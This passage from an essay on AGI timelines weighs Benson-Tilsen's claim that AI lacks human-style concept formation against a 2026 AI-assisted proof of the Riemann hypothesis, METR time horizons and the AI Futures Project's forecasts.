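| 25% | 4 times | about 12 years |
| 10% | 10 times | about 5 years |
| 1% | 100 times | about 6 months |

So Benson-Tilsen could be right that AI lacks an essential ability and still be wrong about the date by decades. If people had to do only a tenth of the work themselves, AGI could arrive in the early 2030s. The times in the table are the shortest possible, because they leave out the time AI would take to do its share and the time people would take to check the results.

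AI could also transform the world without becoming AGI in Benson-Tilsen's sense. The 2023 essay mentions a fairly narrow program that searches for ways to build things atom by atom. He thought such a program could threaten everyone's survival.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a good place to look for new concepts, because proving a hard theorem often seems to require them. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the function

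$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some zeros whose positions are easy to find, the hypothesis puts every zero of this function on a single line, where the real part of $s$ is ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt thought it was not clear that an AI proof was coming soon (quoted in Willison, 2025). The obstacles he listed included long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data, though he allowed that developers might soon overcome some or all of them. In March 2026 Donald Knuth, a founder of computer science, reported that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for weeks. He called this a dramatic advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

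That August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros all lie at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Then on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

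Alpöge says he had found a promising combination of two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, which was to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Suppose there are $N$ solutions. If we can find a polynomial of degree $d$ that isn't zero everywhere but has a zero of multiplicity $m$ at each solution, then

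$$N m \le d, \quad \text{so} \quad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

because a polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeated ones. High multiplicity therefore gives a tight limit on $N$. To check multiplicity we differentiate: $(x-2)^3$ has a triple zero at 2, so its first two derivatives are also zero there. But nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so it was hard to find anything like multiplicity in the original problem.

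The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over primes and their powers up to $X$, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and counts it among tens of such moments.

Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, so this looks like a very creative combination of existing concepts, as Raemon would expect. But replacing multiplicity with a long chain of lifts is also a far-reaching analogy between two areas of mathematics, and Benson-Tilsen had named rich analogies in unfamiliar areas as a sign of understanding. The credit is hard to divide because Alpöge's ideas in the simplified setting led the two of them to consider such chains.

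The proof may contain new concepts that nobody has noticed. It came as about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes mathematicians scrambling to make sense of it. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof by computer and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He is also using AI to help write a guide to the proof, but by 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. A shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November.

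People have got further with the October result. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have unpacked that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". But a proof can have important implications without introducing new concepts. New concepts also have to be explained before other people can use them, and Claude has done less well at explaining. In August Alpöge released a nearly 100-page paper, written using Claude, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta that it was poorly written.

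### What would have changed Benson-Tilsen's mind

Between 2023 and 2025 Benson-Tilsen named several results that would impress him, and AI has achieved at least one of them. He said he would be "pretty impressed" by a language model that could tell valid proofs from invalid ones across a reasonably wide range of mathematics. Models can now write enormous valid proofs, although they use the proof checker Lean to find steps that fail.

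Other tests concern whether AI can produce new concepts. A reader suggested to him, apparently in 2023, that his argument ruled out any concept from a language model becoming widely used in an existing field within three years. He roughly agreed, but said one or two marginal cases wouldn't change his mind. He would expect AGI much sooner if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them. He later softened his view a little, saying AI might manage some limited concept formation. A single proof, even a famous one, doesn't show that a model regularly produces good concepts.

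He would probably respond to the Riemann proof with an argument he had already made in early 2025. He expected AI to do very impressive things on the "algebraic" parts of mathematics, where someone can make progress by manipulating existing concepts. He thought AI would find it much harder to build a world of its own, meaning to invent concepts to understand a subject, then make those concepts the new subject and repeat the process. He admitted he couldn't reliably tell beforehand how algebraic a given problem was.

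This makes his view hard to refute with any one theorem, because he can always conclude that the theorem was more algebraic than it looked. That would be reasonable after one surprise, but after a year of them we should also take more seriously the possibility that models are doing some of what he says they can't.

He did accept one test that would be harder to explain away. An AI would get the rules of logic and the axioms of set theory, but no human mathematics, and would have to discover theorems for itself. In Shapira (2025), in *Is AGI Really Decades Away?*, a debate from November of that year, the task proposed as beyond AI for the next two years was Cantor's theorem, that a set always has more subsets than elements. The proof is very short. Suppose that a rule $f$ assigns a subset $f(x)$ to each element $x$ of a set $S$, and consider

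$$D = \{x \in S : x \notin f(x)\}$$

If $D$ were the subset assigned to some element $d$, then $d$ would belong to $D$ exactly when it didn't. So no rule that assigns a subset to each element can include every subset. Anyone can check this in a minute, and the hard part is thinking of $D$. The Riemann proof is much longer and harder, but Claude had learned from a lot of human mathematics before attempting it, so we can't infer from its success how it would do on Cantor's theorem from scratch. Benson-Tilsen himself had said earlier that he was much less confident about this theorem than about a wide range of problems.

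### Research that is already speeding up

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen also predicted that AI would move gradually from short, common tasks with clear feedback to long, unusual ones without it. He thought more computing power could extend its reach only a little at any one time. The rise in METR's time horizons to as much as 27 hours is hard to reconcile with that limit. But that figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and Benson-Tilsen was more concerned with tasks whose results are hard to judge. METR reports improvement on those too, however.

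Ten days before the Riemann proof, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Every forecaster in the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the earliest forecast gave only an even chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

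A speed-up in research is better evidence than an exam result, because it concerns the work that matters for the forecast and doesn't depend on which abilities AI shares with people. But today's speed-up doesn't show how large it could become. Suppose that AI makes research 1.8 times as fast. This could happen if half the work requires people and AI does the other half nine times as fast, in which case research can never become more than twice as fast. It could also happen if only 1% of the work requires people and AI does the rest about 1.8 times as fast, in which case research could eventually become almost 100 times as fast. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know which parts of research AI has not sped up at all.

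Others expected slower progress. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord said that self-improving AI probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Wiblin finds the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looks, because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Researchers have tried to measure how well models handle such work by having them run simulated vending machines and manage a real café. Wiblin considers the gap between AI's performance on tidy tasks and on messy ones one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

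### Absent, unnecessary or acquired another way

*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes an intuition that language models lack some distinct human capability, as if they were sleepwalking. The essay treats whether such models can become AGI and whether they can automate AI research without it as separate questions. These questions, together with the possibility that AI picks up the ability in some unexpected way, leave three possible outcomes.

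**If AI lacks the ability and research requires it,** AI would keep getting better at problems with checkable answers, but research as a whole would stop speeding up once people were doing nearly all the remaining work. Benson-Tilsen's later dates could then be right despite the Riemann proof. The proof does narrow down what the ability could be, because a person working with AI can prove one of the most famous theorems in mathematics without the AI having it.

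**The ability is absent but not needed.** Models would never form concepts as a child does, but they would automate most research by combining existing concepts. They might eventually design a different kind of AI that has the ability. Forecasts based on the speed of research would be accurate, and the comparison with children would matter mainly for understanding how such systems work.

**AI acquires the ability by another route.** V-JEPA learned from video to expect hidden objects to persist, without an infant's body or upbringing. Models might learn to form mathematical concepts by solving huge numbers of problems. If they did, we would expect mathematicians to start using definitions that a model introduced, and models to rediscover ideas that researchers had kept out of their training data.

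The AI Futures Project's forecast is near enough to help distinguish these outcomes. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 350 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work, by the end of 2027. If AI can do tasks that long by then but still can't replace the best AI researchers, and nobody has deliberately slowed its development, it will be much more likely that AI lacks an ability those researchers need.
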